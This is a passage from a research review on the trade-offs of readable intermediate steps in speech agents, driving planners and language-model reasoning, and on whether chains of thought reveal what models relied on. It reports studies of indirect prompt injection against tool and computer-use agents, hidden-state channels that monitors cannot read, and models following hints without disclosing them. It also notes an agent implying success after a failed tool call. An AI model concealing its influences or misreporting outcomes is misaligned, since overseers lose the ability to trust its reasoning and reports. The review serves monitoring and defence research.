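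The results for private information were much worse, at least for the Gemini models. In these tasks, the user gives a credential, such as an account number or a software access key, and asks the model to repeat, format, check or save it. The model fails if it restates the credential. The failure rates were:

| Model | Text | Clean speech | Varied speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 23.9% | 77.7% | 81.2% |
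| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5% | 89.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 72.6% | 69.5% | 68.8% |
| Kimi-Audio | 66.8% | 62.9% | 65.2% |
| Mimo-Audio | 81.2% | 74.9% | 75.6% |

The open models leaked slightly less in speech than in text, but they protected credentials so poorly in text that speech could hardly have made them worse. Gemini-3-Pro protected credentials fairly well in text but lost most of that protection in speech. The test is strict, since a caller who asks an assistant to repeat their own account number may just want to hear it. Still, an operator who doesn't want credentials repeated can prevent it more reliably in a cascade, by deleting them from the transcript.

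The models did worst when the risk was only in the sound. Gemini-3-Pro responded to a child's voice with a warning or refusal in 39.5% of cases, and GPT-4o-Audio never did. Gemini-3-Pro could usually tell whether the speaker was a child or an adult, answering correctly 83.1% of the time when asked. When the researchers added a written statement that the speaker was a child, its rate of safe responses rose to 85%.

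An ordinary cascade would probably do no better, because its language model would receive only the harmless words. But a cascade with a sound detector like AudioGuard's could add the label "child's voice" to the transcript. If the detector were accurate, that readable label might protect the child better than giving the model the raw audio.

Direct audio also had a weakness that text lacks. When a second voice in the background made an unsafe request, some models complied with requests they would otherwise have handled safely. These cases made up 47% to 82% of unsafe replies in this test, depending on the model.

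VoxSafeBench didn't include a cascade. Its text condition is close to a cascade with a perfect speech recogniser, because the model receives only the correct words. A real cascade would add recognition errors, and its language model might be more or less safe than the models tested.

Aloufi and colleagues found a larger gap between text and speech. They gave harmful requests to two small models, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal, and counted only the replies that showed the model had understood the request. Safety was about 31% worse in speech than in text for Qwen2-Audio and 22% worse for Phi-4-Multimodal. VoxSafeBench tested different and mostly newer models, which may explain why it found a smaller gap in refusals.

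Aloufi and colleagues also tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings with small distortions meant to disrupt it. Its replies became slower and shorter but mostly kept their meaning. This is only mildly reassuring about the danger He and colleagues described, because the distortions weren't designed to make the model give an answer the attacker chose. Aloufi and colleagues conclude that a system's structure drives its safety, but both of their models have the same kind of structure, so the experiment can't show whether a cascade would have been safer.

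### Screenshots and defined tools

AI agents also differ in how structured their inputs and actions are. A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and responds with mouse clicks and keystrokes. An agent with defined tools receives data in named fields and acts by calling a named function, such as one that pays an invoice. Both can encounter an indirect prompt injection, which is a hostile instruction that someone has planted in content the agent reads.

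Seip, Markovinović and Hein (2026) explain in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* that screenshots are harder to guard because they mix an application's own buttons with text written by strangers, without labelling which is which. A click is also ambiguous because it might open a menu or authorise a payment, depending on what is under the cursor.

| | Screenshots and clicks | Defined tools |
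|---|---|---|
| Where hostile instructions can enter | Anything on the screen, such as messages, adverts and sidebars | Text that a tool returns, such as emails, reviews and file contents |
| What the agent sends | A screen position or some keystrokes | A named action with its inputs |
| What a rule can check | The position, if the program also knows what is there | The action, the recipient and the amount |
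| What may still get through | A harmful click that looks routine | A false value in the correct format |

For the agent paying an invoice, a rule could reject any payment above $500 or to an account that isn't on the company's list of suppliers. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the program enforcing such a rule must see every action that affects security before it runs, and the agent must have no way around the program. Even if both conditions hold, the rule may not capture what the user wanted. The second condition fails if the rule covers only the agent's payment tool and the agent can also pay by clicking through the bank's website. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes this gap in Progent, a system that limits tool-using agents to the permissions they need. Progent's rules cover structured tool calls but not clicks or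 raw web requests.

Developers can't always avoid the problem by giving the system tools instead of a screen. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) reports that tools can't complete about a quarter of the tasks in one benchmark, including recolouring slides and heavy work inside a browser.

Another approach separates planning from reading. One model plans and acts but never sees untrusted content, while another reads that content but can't act. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) write that this is hard to apply to computer use, where an agent normally has to look at the screen before choosing each action. Their planner writes a complete plan in advance, with branches for foreseeable situations.

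Seip and colleagues let the planner see part of the screen. Their system uses the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on the screen. The system hides the whole screenshot, then reveals only the regions that its rules identify as trustworthy and blocks clicks anywhere else. In a test with the open model Qwen3.8-27B, no attack on their agent succeeded, and it completed 86.2% of tasks, compared with 18.5% for the design by Foerster and colleagues. Much of this protection comes from restoring a readable description that a plain screenshot lacks.

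A structured format can't guarantee that a value is true. If an attacker changes the account number on an invoice, a tool can return the false number in the right format. Seip and colleagues included attacks like this, and their system compares such values with an independent trusted source before the agent can act on them.

#### What the benchmarks found

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. To succeed, an attack generally had to cause a harmful action and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message. Attempts succeeded 4.82% of the time against agents with tools, 3.13% against agents working from screenshots and 2.51% against coding agents.

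On these figures, defined tools gave no protection by themselves. But the tasks differed between the three settings, and three of the models couldn't take in images, so they counted only towards the figure for tools. The competition measured how well the models resisted hostile instructions, but not how many of the resulting tool calls a well-written rule would have rejected. Being able to reject calls this way is the main security advantage of defined tools.

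The choice of model mattered more than the interface. Overall attack success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often when the two models used screenshots than when they used tools, and the difference was especially large for Gemini 2.5 Pro (16.2% with screenshots and 8.9% with tools).

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) includes a smaller comparison that kept the task the same. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 9 of 104 trials when the model received only the accessibility tree, and in 11 of 105 when it also received a screenshot. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison also didn't test screenshots alone, since the agent had the tree in both conditions.

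Success rates from different benchmarks are not comparable. In the competition, 1.1% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 working from screenshots. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) recorded 83% for a computer-use agent built on the same model, and 50% for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6. That study deliberately used high-risk cases in which the planted text matched what the user had asked for, while the competition's figure includes every failed attempt by participants of varying skill.

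### Astra's stronger defences and less readable reasoning

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection against AI browsers may never be fully solved (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*). But its models have become much harder to hijack. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the share of indirect prompt injections the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of what it had been.

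OpenAI's test used GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI had also used to train Astra, so the result may overstate how well the model resists unfamiliar attacks. An external test by the security company Gray Swan found a smaller improvement, using 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, call tools or operate a computer. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, compared with 27.0% for the earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

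Astra's monitorability fell over the same period, so a model can become more resistant to attack while its reasoning becomes less readable. OpenAI attributes the better resistance to training against an automated attacker, which doesn't require the model's reasoning to be informative to a person. An operator choosing Astra over GPT-5.6 Sol can therefore expect fewer successful injections, but a smaller chance that the chain of thought will reveal one that succeeds.

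## What readable steps cost in speed and quality

A readable step takes time to produce, and later stages lose whatever it leaves out. The ideal way to measure these effects is to compare two systems that differ only in that step. Few published comparisons do this, because a cascade and a speech-to-speech model usually also contain different language models, and the better language model may determine the result.

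### How long callers wait

*Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation* (Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more careful tests. It comes from a company whose agents negotiate haulage rates in Spanish, and it compares three agents over 77 calls each. Two were cascades that used the same recogniser, language model and synthesiser but different software (Pipecat and LiveKit) to connect them. The third was GPT-Live. A program played the haulier using 47 recorded lines from one speaker, so every agent heard the same audio. The program timed the wait from the end of each line to the first sound of a real reply, ignoring short acknowledgements such as "ok".

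| | Pipecat cascade | LiveKit cascade | GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait for a reply | 2.62 s | 3.09 s | 2.44 s |
| Errors across all words | 6.0% | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Errors on amounts of money | 13.0% | 12.6% | 2.9% |
| Calls where an "ok" spoken over the agent ended in a registered deal | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

GPT-Live's lead over the faster cascade was so small that it could be due to chance. By its own timestamps, GPT-Live began to answer 0.8 seconds after the haulier stopped speaking. Most of the remaining wait, about 1.4 seconds, came from sending the audio to OpenAI's service and back. Calling a tool added about a second in all three systems, more than the gap between the fastest and the slowest. A customer waiting for a refund would therefore notice the delay from the tool call more than the delay from the transcript. Popoca Moran and colleagues found that the two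 cascades' software under-reported the wait by 9% and 22%, so developers should be wary of comparing suppliers' own figures.

The errors on amounts are more serious than the delay, because a haulier who says one price and gets another has good reason to complain. The figure for GPT-Live is uncertain because it comes from the transcript the model returns, and the model may have acted on something slightly different. The test also used only one voice and default settings. A developer could tune a cascade to ignore an "ok" spoken while the agent is talking, or have it read back every amount.

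Other tests found a longer delay. *Conversation Coach* (2026) describes a system for practising difficult workplace conversations. The median wait for the first sound was 1.4 seconds with Amazon's speech-to-speech model Nova Sonic 2, and 4.2 seconds with a cascade built around Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Attention-guided Evidence Grounding for Spoken Question Answering* (2026) tested a narrower task, finding the passage that answers a spoken question. An end-to-end model took 238 milliseconds, while nine cascades took 405 to 625. The end-to-end model was also slightly more accurate than any of the cascades.

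Cascades vary too much in speed for one figure to describe them. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) recorded a latency of 10.12 seconds for a cascade made from Whisper, GPT-4o and an OpenAI synthesiser. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists a version of Eleven Realtime, the ElevenLabs cascade described earlier, as the third fastest to produce a sound, at 0.57 seconds. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the slower system also had to call tools.

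Speech-to-speech models also respond more slowly when they do more reasoning. According to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* (2026), GPT-Realtime-2 took 1.12 seconds to produce audio at its lowest effort setting and 2.33 seconds at the setting that gave its best reasoning scores.

### Where the cascade still does better

Cascades are at least competitive with speech-to-speech models on accuracy. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven cascades, three speech-to-speech models and two hybrids on 213 simulated calls to an airline, a healthcare employer's HR desk and an IT help desk, running each call five times. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to make exactly the right changes to a database, follow its instructions, stick to the facts it had, and say important details correctly. The best cascade passed 50.4% of the time and the best speech-to-speech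 model, GPT-Realtime-1.5, passed 46.7%, a difference within the margin of error.

GPT-Realtime-1.5 and the cascade reached similar totals in different ways. GPT-Realtime-1.5 completed the task in 74% of calls, compared with 61% for the cascade. But it scored 0.36 on keeping to its instructions and the facts it had, while the cascade scored 0.75. On average, the share of conversations in which evaluators found policy violations was 25 percentage points higher for speech-to-speech models. Bogavelli and colleagues warn that this comparison is uneven, because an agent that gets further through a call has more chances to break a rule.

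The cascade used GPT-5.4, so its better discipline may come mostly from the language model rather than the transcript. Still, cascades have the advantage that a developer can put almost any text model behind the speech recogniser. *Conversation Coach* likewise rated its cascade substantially better at following directions and staying in role. *VoxMind* (2026) scores a cascade of Whisper and the small text model Qwen3-8B at 64.00, against 54.94 for Kimi-Audio, an open end-to-end model. It concludes that cascades keep an advantage where tone and delay are not the main concern.

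The gap may be closing for simple tasks. In August 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed 91.5% of its tasks at high effort and an ElevenLabs cascade 90.5%. According to the company's *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, the cascade used the supplier's standard set-up, which the testers had not optimised. People generally preferred systems that started speaking sooner, but their preferences did not reliably indicate task success. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live ranked first on preference but completed only 74.6% of tasks. In some conversations, the agent sounded as if it had done what the user asked even though the final tool call had failed.

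Cascades did much worse than speech-to-speech models at turn-taking. EVA-Bench scores this from 0 to 1, penalising both interruptions and long silences. Cascades scored between 0.28 and 0.58, while the speech-to-speech models scored 0.82 or 0.83. The three most accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool. Two others replied in under 2.7 seconds but were much less accurate, so a developer can make a cascade faster by using a weaker language model.

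Cascades' performance also dropped more than that of speech-to-speech models when callers were hard to understand. With French-accented callers, the share of tasks that cascades completed fell by 10 percentage points on average, while none of the speech-to-speech models lost significant accuracy. When Bogavelli and colleagues added coffee-shop noise to the accent, the share fell by 19 points for cascades and by no more than 5 for speech-to-speech models, on average. Recognition errors probably explain much of the cascades' drop. Across the seven cascades, accuracy in transcribing names, codes and dates had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed.

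There is surprisingly little evidence on tone, though people often give it as the reason for processing speech directly. Neither EVA-Bench nor the haulage test scores whether an agent noticed that a caller was upset. The VoxSafeBench results described earlier are a reason to doubt that a model will use the extra information it hears, because Gemini-3-Pro could usually recognise a child's voice but often failed to act on it.

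### Recorded driving and closed-loop driving

For driving, the claimed gains in quality are larger, but the controlled evidence is weaker. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that by 2024 and 2025, end-to-end networks had begun to beat modular stacks on performance and passenger comfort. They attribute this to scale. A network trained on millions of hours of driving can learn how to behave around roadworks or an ambulance without hand-written rules, while engineers can spend years adding rules to a modular system and still miss rare cases.

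Comparing commercial self-driving services can't isolate the effect of the architecture. In Austin in 2025, Waymo ran driverless cars with cameras, radar and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) in an area it had mapped in advance. Tesla used only cameras and put a safety driver in the passenger seat. If one service had fewer crashes, the cause could be the sensors, the supervision or the choice of streets rather than the architecture.

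A better comparison would give a modular planner and a jointly trained one the same sensors and training data, then have both drive in the same simulator. Engineers call this closed-loop testing because each action changes the planner's next inputs. A simpler test replays a recording of a human driver and measures how far the planner's proposed path is from the human's, but the resulting score can be misleading.

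A planner's mistakes don't accumulate when it is tested on a recording. Suppose a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the left every second. Each new frame comes from the human driver's correct position, so a one-second prediction is never more than 10 centimetres out. On a real road, the car would be a metre out after ten seconds, perhaps in another lane, and in a situation that its training data hardly covered. Other road users are also fixed in a recording. If the planner pulls out in front of a van, the van carries on as recorded, and the test can't show whether its driver would have had to brake.

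Staying close to the human's path is also not the same as driving safely. A planner that slows for a cyclist earlier than the human did will score worse, though it may drive better. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a similar difference between two stages of training. Imitation learning rewards a network for resembling human drivers, so the network copies their habits. The reinforcement learning that follows can directly reward larger safety margins and smoother driving, which may move the car off the recorded path. A network could therefore improve in the second stage while its score against recordings got worse.

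Two simulator results described earlier suggest that producing readable output can leave driving quality nearly unchanged or even improve it. CW-Net's required concepts barely changed how its planner drove, and Alpamayo-R1 stayed on the road more often after learning to write explanations. But each result compares two versions of the same planner, so neither shows whether modular systems drive worse than jointly trained ones. That comparison still lacks standard benchmarks, as Kapse complains.

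### Continuous thoughts

Each token of readable reasoning requires another forward pass through the language model. One way to reduce the number of passes is to feed the model's internal state back into it without choosing a word. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) introduced Coconut, an early version of this method.

In Coconut's latent mode, the model's final-layer state becomes its next input, in place of a token. The researchers call this state a continuous thought. They first trained the model on ordinary written reasoning, then replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts in stages, first one step, then two, and so on. They tested the method on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The tests included GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, and ProsQA, which asks the model to find a path through a web of logical statements.

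| | Written reasoning | Coconut | No reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8k, accuracy | 42.9% | 34.1% | 16.5% |
| GSM8k, tokens used | 25.0 | 8.2 | 2.2 |
| ProsQA, accuracy | 77.5% | 97.0% | 76.7% |
| ProsQA, tokens used | 49.4 | 14.2 | 8.2 |

On mathematics, Coconut used a third of the tokens and lost about nine percentage points of accuracy. On ProsQA it seemed to improve both token use and accuracy, and the researchers suggested that a continuous thought could hold several possible next steps at once. Their own control experiment weakens that explanation, because a model given the same staged training without continuous thoughts scored 95.5%. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (2026) later removed the thoughts from four trained models and found that their ProsQA predictions changed by at most 1.0%. Most of the benefit on that test apparently came from the training schedule. The thoughts did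 matter on GSM8k, where the model trained without them scored only 21.6%.

Adding more thoughts also did little to improve the method. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) increased the number of thoughts from 6 to 21 on a mathematics task. Accuracy stayed between 31% and 34%, while the speedup over written reasoning fell from 3.14 times to 1.38 times. Training becomes unstable as well. According to *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026), the internal states can become nearly identical and lose their distinct meanings.

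Newer work has made up some of the lost accuracy. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, write that no earlier latent method matched written reasoning on mathematics in models above a billion parameters, and that the gap grew with model size. Their method, LOTUS, sets aside a block of positions for each reasoning step and refines all the blocks together over a few loops. During training, the model learns to predict, at each position, the word a written solution would have there. With a model of 3 billion parameters, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8k and cut reasoning time by a factor of 2.5, or 6.9 when the written solutions were in full sentences. The saving is real, but the test was school mathematics and the model was small. LOTUS also needs written solutions to learn from.

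### Recurrent depth at equal cost

Recurrent depth, the looping described earlier, is the other way to move reasoning out of text. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Boss Zhipin, has 22 layers and runs them twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, counts this as 44 layer applications. Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance, includes a 48-layer model that runs its layers four times, for 192 layer applications.

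Looping saves the memory that stores the layers' parameters, but little else. Raschka points out that running 22 layers twice takes about as much computation as running 44 different layers once. The looped model must also keep separate records of earlier tokens for each pass, so it needs as much working memory as the deeper model. Halloran (2026), in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon*, found that the second pass effectively doubled peak attention memory, which was a serious obstacle to running the model on a personal computer.

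Nanbeige4.2-3B beat larger models on several tests, but its developers also improved its training data, so we can't tell from its scores how much the loop contributed. To measure the loop's effect, *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, matched models on computation per token, the number of stored parameters, and the memory needed for earlier tokens. It used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small expert networks and each token passes through only a few.

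Running the middle half of the layers twice adds computation, so the researchers made the layers narrower to compensate. Narrower layers have fewer parameters, so they added experts to restore the total. In one case they reduced the width from 1,280 to 1,056 and raised the number of experts per layer from 192 to 288. All three measures then stayed within about 4% of the ordinary model's.

With equal computation, the looped models predicted text better at every size, up to 54 billion parameters. *SMELT* estimates that they needed 6.8% to 10.0% less training computation to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) at a training budget of 10²⁰ calculations, and 14.7% to 18.0% less at ten times that budget. These estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for the highest is 8% to 28%), and budgets for leading models are far larger. *SMELT* says that predictions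 for a much bigger budget, such as 10²⁵, would need training runs at that scale.

The result doesn't carry over to dense models, where every token uses all of the parameters. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Truncate or Not?*, fitted a formula to part of a set of nearly 600 training runs and found that the best use of computation was not to loop, though two loops came close. In a direct comparison, a model that ran its middle layers twice slightly outperformed an ordinary one with 27% fewer parameters and 8% more training computation. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) similarly finds that, when a developer can store more parameters, adding new layers generally gives better quality for the same training computation. A company making a model for phones might therefore choose loops to save memory, while for a company with large data centres the main reason to use them would be savings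 of the kind *SMELT* measured.

### Why training limits the number of loops

Two loops worked best in several studies. In *SMELT*'s test of loop counts, the loss fell from 1.945 with no loop to 1.926 with two, then rose to 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. With compute held fixed, more loops meant narrower layers, and the extra depth did not make up for the lost width. The *Nanbeige4.2-3B* technical report (2026) found that passes beyond the second added only a little quality, slowed training substantially and made it less stable.

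The slowdown comes from how models learn. Training works backwards from the error in the model's prediction, through every calculation that produced the prediction, to find how to adjust each parameter. In a looped model, training has to go back through every repetition, which requires storing the intermediate numbers for each one. Xiong and colleagues estimate that going backwards through a loop takes twice as much computation as running it forwards. Some developers go back through only the last few loops, which takes less computation but gives a biased estimate of how to adjust the parameters. With the same computation, Xiong and colleagues got better results by using fewer loops and going back through all of them.

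Instability has a related cause. Every loop uses the same parameters, so a small disturbance can grow with each pass. A disturbance that grew by a hypothetical 20% per pass would be 1.4 times its original size after two passes and 4.3 times after eight. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a similar problem with Ouro, whose developers began with eight loops, saw sudden jumps in the loss, and cut the number to four. They also failed to get significant gains from reinforcement learning, mainly because Ouro can stop looping early on easy tokens, while standard software for fast text generation is designed for a fixed number of steps. Nanbeige4.2-3B always makes two passes, and its developers did use reinforcement learning.

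Greenblatt worries that a developer could turn up a "dial" after training. *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers* (2026) tried this by running extra loops on small models trained with exactly two. The extra loops made one model worse, raising its loss from 2.93 with two loops to 3.03 with three and 3.53 with six. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that Ouro also became unreliable at greater depth, and that special training slowed the decline without preventing it.

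However, a model can learn to handle a variable number of loops. Huginn's developers varied the number at random during training, and Raschka notes that Huginn kept improving on mathematics and coding beyond eight loops, though it levelled off on a test of common sense. Xiong and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the best number of loops rises slowly as the training budget grows. The present limit of two to four loops therefore depends on compute and technique, and better training methods could raise it.

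### Whether hidden feedback shortens written reasoning

A model that can do more of its work internally might write less of it down. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a design that combines the two approaches to feedback. The model still produces an ordinary token at every step, but it also feeds its top internal state back to the bottom with that token. A monitor would see normal text but could not read this second channel. Measured by opaque serial depth, introduced earlier, the channel could add far more hidden computation than a second loop.

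Running the model with the extra channel adds less than 1% to the computation for each token. Training adds more because the model processes some of the text two or three times. Wang and colleagues trained models with a billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens, and the most thorough version took 1.5 times the usual computation. After further training to follow instructions, it scored 70.7% on school mathematics with feedback switched on. A standard model trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4%, and one trained on a trillion tokens scored 70.1%. The trillion-token model still scored higher on one coding test.

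Before that further training, the model often wrote shorter reasoning when feedback was on. The effect was weaker once the model had learned to follow instructions, or when the prompt included worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples are responsible, because they came from ordinary models, which write out every step. They suggest that a model trained on its own answers with feedback on might stay brief. They did not test this, which is an important gap because reinforcement learning trains leading reasoning models on their own attempts. Raschka adds that the experiment doesn't show whether the shorter reasoning was less faithful, or whether adding ordinary layers would also have shortened it.

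### Gains and losses in the three domains

| | What developers gain without the readable step | What they lose | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Much better turn-taking, fewer errors with accents and noise, and often a shorter wait | A free choice of text model and, in some tests, closer adherence to instructions | Moderate. Several tests agree, but the systems also differ in their language models, and few tests score tone |
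| Driving | Possibly smoother driving and better handling of rare situations | Separate outputs that help engineers trace a fault | Weak. Commercial fleets differ in many ways, and scores against recordings can mislead |
| Language models | Faster reasoning with continuous thoughts; with loops, 7–18% less training computation in mixture-of-experts models or fewer stored parameters in dense ones | Some accuracy with most continuous-thought methods, more difficult training, and possibly some written steps | Moderate for two loops in models up to 54 billion parameters; weak for continuous thoughts in large models |

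## Whether written reasoning shows what the model relied on

Losing a chain of thought matters less if the text didn't reliably show what the model relied on. Researchers usually test this by planting something that influences a model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. Models often don't mention simple influences, but they rarely manage to hide what they are doing when they have to work something out in writing.

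### The hint test

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the usual way to test whether a model's written reasoning shows what it relied on. A researcher asks the model a multiple-choice question and records its answer, say B. The researcher then repeats the question with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the researcher checks whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. Runs without a switch don't count, because the hint had no visible effect. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

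The best-known results come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested models with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hints that changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. After a model learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

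Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or comparable models whose weights anyone can download. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models acknowledged them in 69.7% of those. Rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear link to model size. The kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint told the model | Share of cases where the reasoning acknowledged it |
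|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Models acknowledged hints that involved breaking rules more often than hints that involved social pressure. Their written reasoning is therefore fairly useful for detecting cheating, but less useful for detecting flattery.

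The higher average doesn't show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model may explain the difference. Scores also depend on the judging method. A second method of judging the same 10,276 cases gave an average of 82.6% and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

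Young also searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A person who could read only the answers would therefore miss most of what these imperfect chains of thought disclose.

### Influences that reach an agent through its tools

In most hint tests, the hint is in the user's message, but agents also read web pages, emails and files. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies…*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether models disclose what they find in these sources as readily as hints from the user. They gave 15 open models questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's political views. The evidence appeared either in the user's message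 or in a tool's output, and was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer the user's views.

The model's reasoning passed only if it included an explicit decision to tailor the answer; mentioning the evidence was not enough. For all 15 models, this decision appeared less often when the evidence came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. Among answers that followed the user's views, the gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B.

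This is a concern for the agent that pays invoices, because an attacker's instruction would reach it through a web page it had opened. The comparison is inexact because a user's political preference is not an attack, and a model might be more likely to mention a strange payment instruction. The experimenters also wrote the tool calls themselves and had the models continue from there.

Simple instructions did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to say where each piece of information came from and how it shaped the answer. They compared how often models tailored an answer without saying so when the evidence came from tools and when it came from user messages. The instruction narrowed the gap between the two for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models became less open about evidence in user messages. Telling models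 that a monitor would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven percentage points.

### Unfaithful or only incomplete

A model that doesn't mention a hint may have given a false account of its reasoning or a true but incomplete one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests fail to distinguish the two. A transformer does many calculations in parallel, and any summary in ordinary sentences has to omit most of them.

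They applied other tests to chains of thought that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed. Another trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps. For some models, at least half of the failed chains that they could examine contained a step that affected the answer. The hint could also influence the answer by changing the written reasoning, even when the reasoning didn't mention it.

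Zaman and Srivastava then generated many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, the chance was close to 90% when the hint was a professor's opinion. They interpret the increase with more chains as a sign that the model often omits the hint for lack of space. But a model that mentioned the hint in only 13% of its chains would reach about 90% over 16 independent ones (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), and a monitor has to judge the one chain that the system acts on. When the hint was in metadata, or was a set of black squares beside the suggested answer, generating more chains made little difference. The study also used small models without the reasoning training that leading models receive.

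Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for it in ordinary questions. One sign was a model giving the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifying it with a different argument each time. Unfaithful reasoning was less common in reasoning models than in other models, but it still occurred.

### Tasks that need written working

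A model can easily follow a professor's opinion without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons and colleagues, 2025) tested hints that take some work to decode. A simple hint gives the answer directly, while a complex hint might tell the model to number the letters from A = 0 and find (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4. With X = 23 and D = 3, the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hinted answer is C.

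Dhoot (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, reports that models often followed simple hints without saying so. A complex hint made them barely more likely to choose the answer it suggested, and when they did follow one, their working was visible in the chain of thought.

Emmons and colleagues tested only Google's Gemini models, so Dhoot repeated the experiment with 11 models from six families. Each model received 60 questions that it could usually answer correctly without help. With simple hints, every model chose the hinted answer without disclosing the hint more often than it chose that answer when it had no hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, the largest increase was 5 points.

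This doesn't prove that the models were unable to hide their use of complex hints. They may have ignored hints that were too much trouble to use. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR made sure that the models used the hints. It gave them math problems they had failed in all of ten attempts, along with a hint to the answer and a prompt that encouraged them to use it. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, so a model that got a problem right had almost certainly used the hint.

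METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how well each model could decode them without written working. It collected 21,272 runs on clues that required written working. A model plausibly both hid its working and failed to mention the clue in only three of those runs, and METR suspects it may have misclassified even those.

METR also built a detector, another language model that judged whether the model being tested had solved the problem honestly. The detector could read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It still caught about 99% when the clue was so easy that the model needed no written working.

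A model can give a false account of its reasoning and still be easy to catch. In an example METR invented, the model fails to solve the problem, then claims that "divine inspiration" told it the answer is 23. This account is unfaithful, but any monitor could tell that it isn't a mathematical solution. The test did make detection easier than it might be elsewhere, because a model that can't solve a problem can't easily write a convincing solution. An agent that sabotages code might be able to give a plausible innocent reason for every line.

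#### Why both results can hold

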